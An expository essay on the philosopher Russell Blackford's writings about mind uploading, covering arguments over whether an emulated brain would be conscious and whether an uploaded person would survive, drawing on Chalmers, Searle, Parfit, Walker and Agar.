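# Russell Blackford on mind uploading, personal identity and machine minds

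## Who Russell Blackford is and what he has written about uploading

Russell Blackford is an Australian philosopher and literary critic who has written about emerging technologies and the human future since the late 1990s. *Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014), which he edited with the novelist and science fiction theorist Damien Broderick, collects twenty-one chapters on machine intelligence and on mind uploading, the proposed transfer of a living person's mind to computer hardware. Blackford's own remarks on uploading are brief and scattered across blog posts, an introduction and a few asides. They concern whether a machine could be conscious, whether a person could survive the transfer, and how seriously to take the prospect.

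Blackford has long held an honorary lectureship at the University of Newcastle in New South Wales, and he writes on law, religion and free speech as well as technology. *Humanity Enhanced* (2014) is his book on genetic choice. He is also a science fiction scholar who co-wrote a history of Australian science fiction, and he publishes his own stories.

Blackford was editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* from January 2008 until 2021. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded it in 1998 for academic work that other journals would find too speculative or radical, and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) has published it since 2004. Blackford told readers that he had brought out thirteen issues by 2015, including special issues on machine intelligence and on nonhuman personhood.

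The journal grew out of transhumanism, a movement that favours using technology to extend human capacities and lifespan. Blackford identifies with the movement, with some discomfort. In September 2006, when he was one of the volunteers maintaining Wikipedia's article on transhumanism, he wrote that transhumanists need share little more than the wish to increase human capacities and lifespan, and that everyone should be a transhumanist in that modest sense. He then listed projects that a transhumanist is free to reject, including uploading and fully conscious artificial intelligence. He said that he had substantial reservations about every item on the list but was still willing to identify with the movement. Two years later, in the blog post *Hayles shadow-boxes with transhumanism* (2008), he wrote that his reservations about "the t-word" were a matter of public record.

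### What uploading would involve

In his introduction to the 2014 book, Blackford defines uploading as the idea that "living, functioning minds could be transferred to powerful computer hardware". In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers compares the two main proposals for doing this. Chalmers is best known for naming the "hard problem" of consciousness, which is to explain how a physical brain gives rise to experience.

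In the scan-and-copy proposal, a machine records the structure of a brain in fine detail, and engineers run the record on a computer. The result is a whole brain emulation, a reproduction of that particular brain detailed enough to do what the brain does. The scan might destroy the brain or leave it intact. In the gradual proposal, surgeons or very small machines replace parts of the brain one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job, until no biological tissue remains. There is no separate copy, and the person might stay awake throughout.

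Blackford described both routes in another post, *Pickering on "transhumanism"* (2008). The sociologist Andrew Pickering thought transhumanists wanted a disembodied rational mind, without the unconscious. Blackford replied that he had never seen any transhumanist thinker propose this. He said they hope to reproduce the entire personality, including unconscious drives and underlying values, on a new substrate (the physical material in which a mind is realised, such as neurons or silicon). This proposal is less crude than the one Pickering attacked and also more demanding, since an emulation that reasoned well but lost the person's temper and attachments would count as a failure.

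### Two questions that come apart

Even if engineers get mind uploading to work, one can still ask whether the thing in the computer is conscious and whether it is the person who underwent the procedure. These questions are easy to confuse because someone who imagines waking up inside a computer has already assumed that the answer to both is yes.

In one hypothetical case, a hospital scans a woman's brain without harming it and starts a conscious emulation. The emulation remembers signing the consent form, recognises her children's names and is delighted that the procedure worked. Someone new is having experiences, but nothing seems to have happened to the woman herself. If she had a fatal illness, she still has it. So a person could be convinced that emulations are conscious and still deny that this woman has moved into the computer.

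Whether the uploaded person survives depends more closely on whether the emulation is conscious than the reverse. If the emulation has no experience at all, it is hard to see how she could have survived as it in any sense she would care about. But even if it is conscious, she may not have survived.

Other writers on uploading draw much the same distinction. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, sorts objections to uploading into those about the computer platform and those about personal identity, meaning what makes someone the same person over time. Broderick, in his introduction to the 2014 book, asks first whether the uploaded personality is conscious and then whether it is "you or your twin, or something unprecedented". He also asks whether, if the hardware burns and technicians reinstall last week's back-up, the restored upload is the same individual as the lost one, a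 question that has no counterpart in ordinary life.

Blackford also separates the issues, though he has not always divided them the same way. In a post of 27 June 2008 he distinguished whether uploading will ever be technologically possible from whether it would preserve identity or amount to survival. On survival he referred to Derek Parfit, the British philosopher who argued that identity might not be what matters in survival. Blackford did not treat consciousness as a separate question in that passage, but the 2014 introduction has a section, "Machines that think?", on whether a computer could have a mind, and a later one on personal identity and survival. In the 2008 passage he was reporting disagreements among transhumanists to show that a critic had mistaken one vision of the future for the creed of a whole movement, and he did not say there which side he took.

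### The writings in order

The earliest relevant piece is "Singularity Shadow", an article for the Australian magazine *Quadrant* from about 1998. Blackford later said it made some cautionary points about technology, for instance that advances bring trade-offs and that people put inventions to uses nobody planned. The next relevant pieces are posts on his blog, *Metamagician and the Hellfire Club*. A post from September 2006 places uploading among the optional projects of transhumanism. That month Blackford also spoke at a university forum in Melbourne on the technological singularity, the conjectured point at which machine intelligence advances beyond what humans can predict, and he was preparing a short course on transhumanism for philosophy honours students.

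Blackford's fullest early writing on uploading dates from the middle of 2008. *The Global Spiral*, an online magazine of the Metanexus Institute, had published six articles on transhumanism, most of them hostile. Blackford planned to answer one a day, but admitted after the first that he could not keep up the pace. Three of the resulting posts touch on uploading: those of 27 June on the editor's introduction, 30 June on the literary critic Katherine Hayles, and 2 July on Pickering. In the posts on Hayles and Pickering, he says that he himself is sceptical about uploading, but he also criticises their arguments against it or against transhumanism.

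Blackford told his readers that June that he used his blog partly to draft ideas for more formal publication. The posts are quick pieces written in irritation at particular opponents, and it would be unfair to treat a phrase in one of them as a considered thesis. But they contain his plainest first-person statements about uploading, and their scepticism agrees with what he had written in 2006. A guest post and an article answering the theologian Ted Peters, another of the *Global Spiral* contributors, followed in 2009.

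His chapter "The Great Transition: Ideas and Anxieties" appeared in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013), an anthology of the movement's classic and recent essays. It opens the book's last part, which is titled after the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's description of transhumanism as the world's most dangerous idea. Blackford presents transhumanism as a broad intellectual movement with two core ideas, that human beings are in transition towards something with greater capacities and that the transition is welcome. His examples are all changes to living bodies, namely modified DNA, better prosthetic limbs and devices that mesh with the brain. Other chapters, by the neuroscientist Randal Koene and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, address uploading directly. Blackford's chapter bears on it indirectly, mostly through what he says about remaining the same individual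 through a long series of changes.

"Bring on the Machines", on pages 11 to 25 of Blackford and Broderick, is the main text. It is the only place where Blackford sets out, under his own name and at some length, the arguments about machine consciousness and about surviving an upload. Because it is also an editor's introduction, he has to say what each contributor thinks and encourage the reader to continue.

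The last item is a book, *At the Dawn of a Great Transition* (Blackford 2021), about radical enhancement, meaning technology that would push human capacities far beyond anything yet seen. The publisher's examples are outrunning any Olympic athlete, being dramatically smarter than Einstein and living for hundreds or thousands of years. Blackford announced the book on his blog in *At the Dawn of a Great Transition has been published* (2021). In a later post introducing an extract from its opening pages, he wrote that in it he wrestles with "the philosophical pros and cons of radical human enhancement". This subject is wider than uploading, since a person can be radically enhanced without being moved into a computer. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford 2021), an article from the end of the same year, traces how people came to imagine a technological future. It mentions uploaded minds alongside cyborgs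 as part of the imagery that 1980s cyberpunk fiction made familiar, but its main worked example is longer life.

Searches turn up no piece by Blackford on uploading at the IEET, although he spent years at its journal. They do turn up two editorial pieces, neither of them a reprinted blog post. *Celebrating our past, imagining our future* (Blackford, 2008) presents his plans for the journal, and a 2015 message explains a backlog of submissions.

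### Reading an editor

Blackford's name is on the cover of *Intelligence Unbound*, but he could not agree with everything in it, since the contributors contradict one another. They include Max More, who according to Broderick intends to upload when he can, and Iain Thomson and James Bodington, whose chapter is subtitled "Why Death is Better than the Alternative". Koene explains how neuroscience might achieve whole brain emulation within decades. Chalmers's chapter is an excerpt from a 2010 paper, and the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci answers it in a "counter-analysis". Several more chapters debate whether an upload would be the same person, and others describe life as an emulation.

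In his introduction to the book he edited with Blackford, Broderick writes, "No single viewpoint is privileged throughout". Blackford had run the journal in a similar spirit. In his 2008 message he welcomed views from radical enthusiasm to scepticism, so long as the scholarship was good, but said the journal would never cater for the audience of a technophobic one. In the November 2011 issue, Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (pages 23 to 36), argues that a risk of failure that nobody can eliminate makes it irrational to upload. Walker, in the next paper, argues that the identity problems are no worse for uploading than for the imaginary body swaps that philosophers already discuss. Blackford published both papers, and both men had chapters in his book three years later.

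Broderick's opinions can't be taken as Blackford's either. Broderick bases his estimate on a Japanese supercomputer that, by his account, needed forty minutes to simulate a hundredth of a second of brain activity. Keeping pace with a brain would therefore take roughly 240,000 times the power. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, that is about eighteen doublings, and Broderick expects a suitable machine in perhaps thirty years. Blackford had already written, in *Pickering on "transhumanism"*, that people who think uploading needs only sufficiently powerful hardware are naive about the other problems.

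Blackford's introduction mixes his own views with other people's. He paraphrases the roboticist Hans Moravec's suggestion that flesh-and-blood bodies may soon play a shrinking part in the world, then asks whether anything like this is plausible and urges caution. He also reports Koene's confidence as Koene's own. When Blackford argues for himself, he often does so conditionally, as when he says that if computation is what matters for having a mind, then a suitably programmed computer could have sensations and desires like ours. Someone could accept this conditional and still think that no computer will ever feel anything.

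## Could a machine be conscious?

In "Machines that think?", the second section of his introduction to Blackford and Broderick, Blackford asks whether a sufficiently advanced computer could be conscious, be a "self", or run some kind of software personality. A machine could be extremely clever without any of this, and he grants that it might solve problems that have defeated people. But if it thinks only as present computers do, he writes, "much of the charm is lost". He is interested in machines with sensations, emotions and desires comparable to those of humans.

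Blackford starts by citing "seemingly strong arguments" that mental states result from complex physical structures and events in the body, above all in the brain. He reports that most philosophers of mind believe thought and sensation depend causally on the nervous system. How the brain produces them is a mystery. In his example, something about the organisation of a person's brain makes it true that she believes lions are carnivores, but Blackford doesn't claim to know what.

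Functionalists can explain belief fairly easily because they can say a lot about what a belief does. For example, someone who thinks lions are carnivores will keep her goats away from them. It is much harder to say what the hurting in a pain does beyond what the nerve signals do. Chalmers illustrates the difficulty with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist who has lived in a black-and-white room and knows everything about the physical processes of colour vision, but does not know what it is like to see red. Chalmers thinks that complete knowledge of a system's structure might tell us that it is alive and even intelligent without telling us whether it has any experience, and that nobody has a "consciousness meter" to settle the question. Blackford treats belief, sensation, desire and puzzlement together, so a reader who accepts his reasoning about machine beliefs might still be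 unsure whether it applies to machine pain.

### Two conditionals and a tornado

Blackford then works out what would follow from two answers to the mystery. The first is that what matters about the brain is that it performs a kind of computation. Engineers could then build another physical system, program it to perform the same computation, and expect it to have the same mental states. He calls such a system a "functional isomorph" of the brain, meaning that it has the same functional organisation even if it is made of quite different material. A stream of mental states would also be "multiply realizable", meaning that different kinds of physical system could each have it, much as the same game of chess can be played on a wooden board or a screen.

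If consciousness depends on something else, perhaps the brain's physical composition or the physical products of its activity, then a computer simulation of a brain would be only a model. In that case, Blackford says, the simulation will not produce "full-scale machine intelligence", his term for a machine mind that really feels and experiences things. This would not rule out machine consciousness altogether, since someone might build a machine that had whatever the simulation lacked.

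Blackford uses a tornado to explain the difference between a simulation and the real thing. A computer model of a tornado can be accurate in every detail, but it will never damage a house. A real tornado does damage because air hits trees, cars and houses at high speed, and no such air is moving inside the computer.

Blackford uses the model tornado as a contrast with the artificial brain, not as an argument against conscious machines. If computation is what matters for having a mind, the artificial brain differs from the model tornado because it already performs the relevant computation. The tornado example shows that some powers do not carry over into a simulation, but not that consciousness is one of them. Chalmers makes the point by noting that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer is a computer. The dispute is over whether consciousness depends only on organisation,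 as being a computer does, or on something more, as wetness does.

Connecting a weather model to the outside world through a row of industrial fans would not turn the model into a tornado. Similarly, an emulated brain could have cameras for eyes and a robot arm, and could break a real window, but that would not show that it was conscious.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers thinks functionalist theories are closer to the truth. He grants that nobody has any idea how a silicon system could be conscious, but he thinks we are just as far from explaining how neurons could be. Since he knows of no principled difference between the two, he assumes by default that both can be conscious. This argument is not strong on its own, because we already know of conscious animals but not of any conscious chip.

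Chalmers has a better argument, which begins with a perfect upload. For every neuron in the original brain, the upload has a computational element with exactly the same inputs and outputs, and likewise for any other part of the brain that makes a difference. When an image reaches the upload's artificial eyes, activity passes through counterparts of the optic nerve, the visual cortex and later areas, and ends in an action like the one the original brain would have produced. The argument depends on the assumption that such an upload is possible, which is false if neurons do something that no computation can reproduce.

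He then asks what would happen to a patient during the gradual procedure, as devices replace her neurons one at a time. Each device does exactly what its neuron did, so the rest of her brain carries on as before, and so does she. If she said at the outset that she was conscious, she says so throughout. By the end she has no neurons left, and her consciousness has either disappeared suddenly, faded, or stayed.

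If her experience disappeared suddenly, a single replacement must have extinguished it. Suppose that step replaced a small cluster of cells, and the procedure is run again with the cluster replaced in ten smaller steps. Either her experience fades over the ten steps, which is the second possibility, or it vanishes at one of them, and that step can be divided again. If it always vanishes at a single step, her whole conscious life ultimately depends on one neuron or a piece of one, which Chalmers considers extremely unlikely.

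If the patient's consciousness faded during the upload, then halfway through she would still be conscious but would have lost much of her experience. She might hear but no longer see, or see only in black and white. Yet she would still sort red socks from green ones and insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers also finds this implausible, because she would be deeply out of touch with her own experience while functioning perfectly well. Patients with Anton's syndrome are blind and insist that they can see, but they have brain damage and walk into furniture, whereas Chalmers's patient functions normally. He concludes that her consciousness most plausibly stays throughout, and that a full upload would be conscious as well.

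John Searle, the American philosopher who did most to develop the biological theory, had imagined the middle of this process differently. In a 1992 book he described a patient who notices her experience shrinking and wants to cry out that she is going blind, but hears her own voice calmly reporting a red object in front of her. But by hypothesis her remaining neurons fire just as they always did, and the devices do the work of the rest, so her new, horrified thought would have no physical counterpart. This is a good reply to Searle's version, but it is less effective against someone who says that the patient notices nothing because there is less and less of her to notice it. Chalmers admits that the process could still, logically, turn people into zombies, which in philosophy are beings that behave normally but have no experience.

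He also predicts that few people would take this possibility seriously once they had friends and relatives who behaved normally after having parts of their brains replaced. He is probably right, but devices that preserved behaviour and destroyed experience would be just as convincing.

The argument so far is meant to show that an isomorph has some conscious experience, but not that it has the same experience as the original. For that, Chalmers uses his 1996 "dancing qualia" argument (qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red). Suppose that a silicon version of some visual circuit produced an experience of blue where the neurons had produced red. A surgeon could install both circuits with a switch between them. Flipping the switch would change the patient's experience from red to blue or back again, but she would notice nothing, because her brain would function identically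 either way. Chalmers thinks this is too absurd to accept. He concludes that systems with the same causal organisation have the same conscious states, whatever they are made of, a claim known as organizational invariance. A similar idea appeared on Blackford's blog in 2008 under the name "substrate invariance".

### Searle, Pigliucci and the biological theory

According to Blackford, Searle argued for decades that the information processing in a digital computer cannot by itself cause sensations, beliefs or thoughts. On this view, a computer's output is not about anything until someone with a mind interprets it. Nothing in the machine determines whether a string of digits represents a bank balance or a month's rainfall.

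Searle's best-known illustration, from 1980, is the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook, which tells him which Chinese characters to send out in response to those that come in. The rules are so good that people outside take him for a native speaker. He is carrying out the program, but he understands none of the conversation. One common objection, and the one that bears on uploading, is that a program that copied the neuron firings of a Chinese speaker would understand Chinese. Searle answered it by giving the man a system of water pipes. Each connection in the pipes stands for a synapse in the speaker's brain, and the man opens and shuts valves according to the rules until the right answer comes out. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

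Functionalists reply that the man is only a component and doesn't need to understand the conversation, just as a single neuron doesn't. Perhaps the whole system understands it. People who already find functionalism plausible tend to accept this reply, while others tend to find it ridiculous, so the pipe example is more useful for showing what functionalists have to believe than for refuting functionalism.

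Searle held that "mental states are biological phenomena", as much a part of life as growth or digestion. Nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk, or one of photosynthesis to produce sugar. He suspected that people expect a simulation to produce a mind only because they are still dualists at heart, who think of the mind as formal and separate from any particular matter. The charge is awkward for functionalists, many of whom believe they rejected dualism long ago. But the comparison with milk and sugar has the same limitation as the tornado comparison. Milk is a substance, and it is far from obvious that a thought is one. A simulation can produce real results that aren't substances, as a simulated pocket calculator does when it gives correct sums.

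Chalmers describes biological theorists as holding that no nonbiological system can be conscious. Massimo Pigliucci, who defends the biological theory in the 2014 book, rejects this description, and Blackford relays his correction. Biological theorists deny that a machine can think and be conscious merely by doing the kind of information processing a digital computer can do. They don't strictly insist that every conscious system must be biological, nor do they deny that a system's causal structure matters. According to Blackford, Searle and Pigliucci both concede that some unknown kind of physical system might have causal powers similar to the brain's.

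This makes the biological theory harder to attack. A tornado's power does not depend on one exact mixture of gases, since a whirlwind of pure nitrogen would flatten a house just as ordinary air would. But no computer model of a tornado will ever have that power. Biological theorists can likewise say that an artificial brain that reproduced the relevant chemistry might be conscious, while a program that only described the chemistry would not be.

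Biological theorists can also resist Chalmers's argument at a particular step. The argument is most persuasive when the replacements are devices that exchange real signals with the living neurons around them. A biological theorist might accept that these devices preserve consciousness, but not that a single processor would do so by storing a number for each neuron and updating the numbers in turn. Chalmers allows for both arrangements and does not think the difference matters, provided that the causal organisation is the same. His opponent has to explain what is lost in going from circuits to software, and why the patient would not notice, since her behaviour would be the same in either case.

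John Danaher, who wrote about the exchange for the IEET, counts four reasons Pigliucci gives for doubting that uploads would be conscious, two against the computational theory of mind and two against functionalism. Danaher thinks some of Pigliucci's arguments have merit and others don't address what Chalmers said. He also points out that Pigliucci thinks the case for uploading depends on a computational theory of consciousness. Chalmers's replacement argument instead starts by assuming that computation can reproduce the behaviour of neurons, then asks what would happen to experience.

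### Where Blackford stands

Blackford sets out the dispute on pages 13 and 14 without siding with either man. He says that the biological theorists' concession leaves a mystery about what is crucial in the brain and its functioning. If some other physical system might be conscious, Searle and Pigliucci can't say which of the brain's causal powers it would need. Blackford adds that it is "not clear why thought or sensation should require particular material", and returns to the tornado for a contrast. The publisher's free sample of the book ends there, in the middle of his sentence, so any account of how he completes the point would be a guess.

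His remark raises some difficulty for the biological view, because we can explain why a tornado needs moving air but have no comparable explanation of why a mind should need neurons. Functionalists, for their part, can't explain why the right computation should feel like anything. Blackford asserts only that the biological view leaves something unexplained, not that no explanation exists. He may lean towards Chalmers, as the passage might suggest, but he doesn't say so. His reservations in 2006 about creating fully conscious artificial intelligence don't settle whether he thinks a machine could be conscious, since a person can object to a project that he thinks would succeed.

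Blackford's later work on science fiction approaches conscious machines differently. *Science Fiction and the Moral Imagination* (Blackford, 2017) has a chapter called "Aliens, Robots, Mutants, and Others". In *Science Fiction & Philosophy*, a Skeptic Ink interview about the book, he said he uses the term "Intelligent Others" for the genre's rational non-human beings. He wanted to know what they signify in stories, how writers use them to engage with moral questions, and how people would regard such beings if they really met them. One can pursue these questions without deciding whether a machine could be conscious. A novelist can make a robot conscious by saying that it is, and readers accept this.

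The answer would greatly affect how people ought to treat a real robot. In a September 2006 blog post about children conceived by IVF, Blackford wrote that people are owed concern and respect because of properties such as vulnerability to suffering and the capacity for reason, and that it makes no difference whether technology helped to create them. If one applies the same test to a machine, its artificial origin would not count against it, and much would depend on whether it could suffer.

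Searches turn up nothing by Blackford on whether language models are conscious, although the dispute he described in 2014 now extends to them. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reports that most scientists and philosophers of mind accept some version of "substrate flexibility", the view that systems made of very different materials, including silicon, could be conscious. That view doesn't imply that any existing AI system is conscious. A language model is not a neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain, so Chalmers's replacement argument does not cover it, and a functionalist still has to work out which kind of organisation matters and whether the model has it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who takes the biological side, concludes in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that real artificial consciousness is unlikely on current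 trajectories but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more brain-like or life-like. This fits the concession that Blackford attributes to Searle and Pigliucci. Schneider, in *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, denies that large language models like ChatGPT are conscious but regards some other existing systems as "serious contenders". Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness*, a book he was drafting in 2026, is more sceptical about the whole debate. He argues that experts do not know whether AI could be conscious in the near term, and that it might be impossible but is not obviously so.

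## Would an uploaded person be the same person?

Blackford's introduction to Blackford and Broderick has a third section called "Into the machine…?" and a fourth called "Personal identity and survival". The publisher's free sample ends before both sections, and their titles don't reveal whether he thinks a person can survive an upload. His earlier remarks on the subject consist of a few sentences from June 2008.

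In his 27 June post, which cites Parfit, Blackford says the dispute is over whether uploading "preserves personal identity and/or constitutes personal survival". The "and/or" matters because Parfit thought someone could have everything worth wanting in survival even if identity was not preserved.

Parfit argued for this by imagining a man who divides in two. Surgeons transplant each half of the man's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up remembering his life. They are two people, so he cannot be both, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. It seems to follow that he is neither. But if one of the transplants had failed, the remaining patient would have had an excellent claim to be him, and it would be odd if the success of the other operation killed him. Parfit concluded that people should care about the psychological connection (continuing memories, intentions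 and character) and that identity matters much less than they suppose.

The other remark comes three days later, in *Hayles shadow-boxes with transhumanism*. Katherine Hayles had claimed a decade earlier that transhumanism rests on an illegitimate extension of information theory, because transhumanists picture the mind as something that could be moved into a computer. She had thought this objection decisive and wondered why the movement was still growing. Blackford replied that, as far as he could see, she never established her claim. He suspected she was "simply out of her depth" in the philosophy of mind and personal identity, as he thought most literary critics were.

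This is harsh coming from a literary critic and philosopher, and he does not say which step of her argument fails. He shares her scepticism about "the prospect of uploading", but the post does not make clear whether he doubts the engineering, the survival of the person, or both.

### A patient who dies after the scan

Suppose the woman whose brain the hospital scanned without harming it does have a fatal illness. The scan takes place on Monday, and a conscious emulation is running by evening. On Thursday she says goodbye to her daughter, and on Friday she dies. The emulation remembers her whole life up to Monday but not the goodbye. Has she survived?

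Parfit discussed a similar case. A scanner sends a traveller's blueprint to Mars, where a machine builds a replica, but the scanner also damages the traveller's heart, leaving him only days to live. Parfit concluded that having such a replica is about as good as ordinary survival, though he admitted that he found this hard to keep believing.

Chalmers builds an argument for pessimism from a case in which the scan is harmless. A computer runs a copy of him, DigiDave, while the original, BioDave, carries on as before. It is natural to say that BioDave is Dave, and keeps Dave's house and friends, and that DigiDave is someone new. But if Dave did not survive as DigiDave when his brain was left alone, it is hard to see why he would have done so had the scan destroyed it, since the same process would be running in the same computer. It follows that destructive uploading is death, even if the emulation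 is conscious.

An optimist can reply that survival depends partly on who else is around. On Robert Nozick's "closest continuer" theory, a person survives as whichever later being continues them most closely, provided it is close enough. DigiDave could therefore be Dave after a destructive scan, but not after a harmless one, because BioDave would be the closer continuer. This reply has an odd consequence for the dying woman. She is still alive on Thursday, so the emulation is not her. Her death on Friday changes nothing inside the computer, and it would be strange if it turned the emulation into her. Yet the theory implies that she would have survived if the scan on Monday had destroyed her brain, so she fails to survive because the hospital used a harmless scan.

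If the optimist says instead that Dave survives as both, then BioDave and DigiDave are one person, who can be dead in a hospital and alive in a computer at the same time. Few people will want to say that without changing what they mean by "the same person".

Chalmers counters this with an argument from gradual uploading. Each month, a surgeon replaces one per cent of Dave's brain with a circuit that does the same job, and after a hundred months no biological brain is left. Dave<sub>n</sub> is the person after *n* months. Replacing one per cent of a brain in this way does not seem to kill anybody, so Dave<sub>1</sub> is Dave, Dave<sub>2</sub> is Dave<sub>1</sub>, and so on. Identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C), so Dave<sub>100</sub> is Dave. If a hundred months is slow enough, a hundred hours probably is too, and it is hard to say at what speed the procedure would begin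 to kill him. By extension, the argument suggests that he would survive even an instant replacement.

Reasoning of this form can go wrong. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but taking enough grains leaves no heap. A pessimist can therefore say that Dave ceases to exist at some point in the process, or gradually, even though no single operation looks fatal. This is a fair reply, but the pessimist must then accept that Dave dies without noticing, while the patient talks normally throughout.

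The two arguments reach opposite conclusions about destructive uploading, so at least one of them is unsound. Chalmers does not claim to know which, but he says he would happily upload gradually rather than go on in an increasingly slow biological body. This should not reassure the dying woman, because no chain of small replacements connects her brain to the computer.

### Does going slowly help?

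Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, who reply to Chalmers in the 2014 book, are pessimistic about both instant and gradual destructive uploading. They start from the metaphysics of how things persist. An ordinary object gets from one place to another by travelling through the places in between. In an instant upload, one machine reads and destroys the brain and another uses the information to start something elsewhere, so the brain does not travel at all. They also doubt the weaker suggestion that the emulation, though not identical to the original person, might still be a continuation of that person.

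Corabi and Schneider think that exactly the same issues arise when the process is gradual. That is understandable if each piece of the brain is destroyed in turn and its replacement starts up in a distant computer, since this looks like the instant procedure carried out in stages. It is less obvious if the replacements go inside the patient's skull. Living bodies also replace their matter bit by bit, and nobody thinks this kills them, because the new material joins a structure that is still there and still working. An artificial neuron wired in among living ones also joins such a structure. Corabi and Schneider could answer that silicon is a more drastic change than fresh protein, but then they would be objecting to the material rather than to the break in the person's path through space.

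On their view, the dying woman stayed in the hospital bed, and only information about her was transferred. Pigliucci, who doubts that an emulation would be conscious, also regards destructive uploading as killing the person and making a copy. According to both chapters, neither kind of scan transfers the person, but a harmless scan makes this easier to see because the original is still there to say that she has not moved.

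### One person, many copies

Mark Walker's answer depends on the distinction between a type and its tokens. The word "reference" contains four tokens of a single type, the letter *e*. Walker holds that both type identity and token identity are important in a person's life. In his view, uploading preserves the type but not the token, and he argues that even the token may have good reason to accept this loss.

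Treating a person as a type removes the contradiction in saying that the dying woman is and is not the emulation. From Monday to Friday there are two tokens of one person. One can die while the other lives, so the type still has a living token after Friday. This view also offers an answer to Broderick's question about reinstalling an upload from last week's back-up, since the restored upload would be a new token of the same type.

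The difficulty is that people change much more than tokens of a letter do. The emulation already has no memory of the Thursday goodbye. If the woman had recovered, she and the emulation might after twenty years have had different friends, different politics and no wish to meet. Walker needs a type broad enough to include someone at twenty and at fifty, since otherwise people would not survive ordinary life, but narrow enough that two people who have grown apart eventually stop counting as one. The woman in the bed is also a token, not the type. She may be glad that her children will have someone who remembers them, and still feel that this is not what she hoped for when she asked whether she would live.

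Walker compares uploading to body swaps. In the most famous of these, John Locke imagined a prince's consciousness entering a cobbler's body, and thought that the resulting person would be the prince. Readers who agree with Locke already accept that a person can change bodies, so they can't consistently reject uploading merely because it involves a new body. But in Locke's story the prince leaves his old body behind, so only one person has his consciousness after the swap.

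*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* raises a further problem for this kind of defence of uploading. Defenders usually argue that uploading is possible because a person is just a pattern of psychological or physical characteristics, but they want to upload so that they themselves will be there to enjoy the result. Following Parfit, the paper holds that one's own survival matters in this way only if identity is a further fact beyond the pattern. Defenders who accept the pattern view therefore lose their usual reason for wanting to upload, and if they adopt the further-fact view to recover it, it becomes doubtful that uploading would work. A transhumanist could escape the dilemma by wanting the pattern to continue for its own sake, much as Walker suggests, but that is different from wanting not to die.

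### Agar's wager

Nicholas Agar tries to decide whether to upload without settling any of this. His chapter adapts Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God even if nobody can prove that God exists, into what he calls "Searle's Wager". If Searle is right that running a program does not produce a mind, then someone who uploads destructively is dead, even if the emulation claims otherwise. If Searle is wrong, the uploader gains a faster and more durable existence. But a society able to upload people would probably also have very good medicine, so someone who declined could expect a long and healthy biological life. Agar concludes that uploading risks death for an improvement that people can do without. The wager is about consciousness, but doubt about identity would support the same conclusion, since a person who uploads destructively does not survive if the emulation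 is conscious but is somebody else.

The strength of Agar's argument depends on how much better life as an upload would be. Let *p* be the chance that uploading kills, *U* the value of life as an upload, and *S* the value of staying biological. Uploading has the higher expected value when (1 − *p*)*U* is greater than *S*. If life as an upload would be only five per cent better, a one-in-twenty chance of death is enough to favour staying biological. If it would be ten times better, expected value favours uploading unless the chance of death is at least ninety per cent. So besides pointing to a risk that nobody can eliminate, Agar has to persuade people that *U* is not enormously greater than *S*, or that expected value is the wrong guide when one's life is at stake. A reviewer of Blackford and Broderick for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* doubted that committed transhumanists would follow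 his advice, since they may value the outcomes very differently.

The dying woman risks little in the wager. Her scan was harmless, so it did not increase her chance of dying. Even if the hospital had offered a destructive scan on Monday, she would have risked four days of life, one of which she wanted for her daughter. Agar's argument applies much better to a healthy person of forty.

### Broderick's introduction

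In his introduction to Blackford and Broderick, Damien Broderick writes that if the mind is the working of the brain and body, nothing in principle prevents people from copying its structure into a faster and tougher material. He imagines a complete emulation that receives the same kinds of sensory data as its original, and says it would surely feel that it was that person. But the emulation in the hospital would also feel that it was the woman, even while she was still alive down the corridor, so the feeling cannot settle whether an emulation is the same person as its original.

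Broderick then develops the doubt himself. Evolution gives people some tendency to make sacrifices for relatives who share their genes, and by that reasoning a dozen clones would more than make up for the loss of one original. He observes that the original might be less willing to die for them. He then supposes that the copies have all of the original's memories, and asks why that should make anyone more willing to die for them. Next he considers someone who is dying anyway, or who is losing brain cells to a disease that will soon leave too little to scan. Waiting is now risky too, so refusing is no longer obviously sensible. He also points out that people assume the same person wakes up after ten years in a coma.

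Blackford says the question is open, and that holding this view does not make anyone a hostile "upload skeptic". He also calls it moot in one sense, because people who are convinced that they would survive will buy the service as soon as it exists, and their emulations will probably not regret it. This prediction is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the customers survive, because an emulation that was somebody else would be just as satisfied.

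In a note, Broderick mentions an exception from fiction. The uploads in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* tend to kill themselves once they understand that they are copies. Blackford refers to the same novel in his reply to Hayles, who had cited it for the horror of discovering that one is an electronic copy. He says that stories like this may criticise naive optimism about the future, but they are not critiques of transhumanism itself. He does not say whether the characters are right to be horrified.

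### Blackford on changing and surviving

Blackford returned to personal identity, in connection with long life, in the 2021 book *At the Dawn of a Great Transition*. Its contents page lists sections called "Leaving yourself behind", "Personal identity and radical life extension" and "A magical and scary scenario". Only these headings are free to read on the publisher's page, and they do not mention uploading.

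His article from the same year gives some idea of his approach. Blackford reports that Agar fears extreme longevity might threaten people's "ongoing personal identities", along with their attachments to loved ones and favoured causes. He accepts that people who stopped ageing would become very different, with new desires and standards of judgement. But he points out that people already make choices that will change their values, such as having children or joining the army, and that most of them don't want to stay the same for ever. He also says that the larger transformation enhancement might bring to the species "is not the same as death".

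Someone could agree with all of this and still think that the woman in the hospital is dead. A person who lives for a thousand years may end up with nothing in common with her younger self, but she has one body and one unbroken history, and nobody else has a claim to be her. On Monday evening the emulation is as much like the woman as anything could be, but she is still alive in bed, so the emulation is not the only one with a claim to be her.

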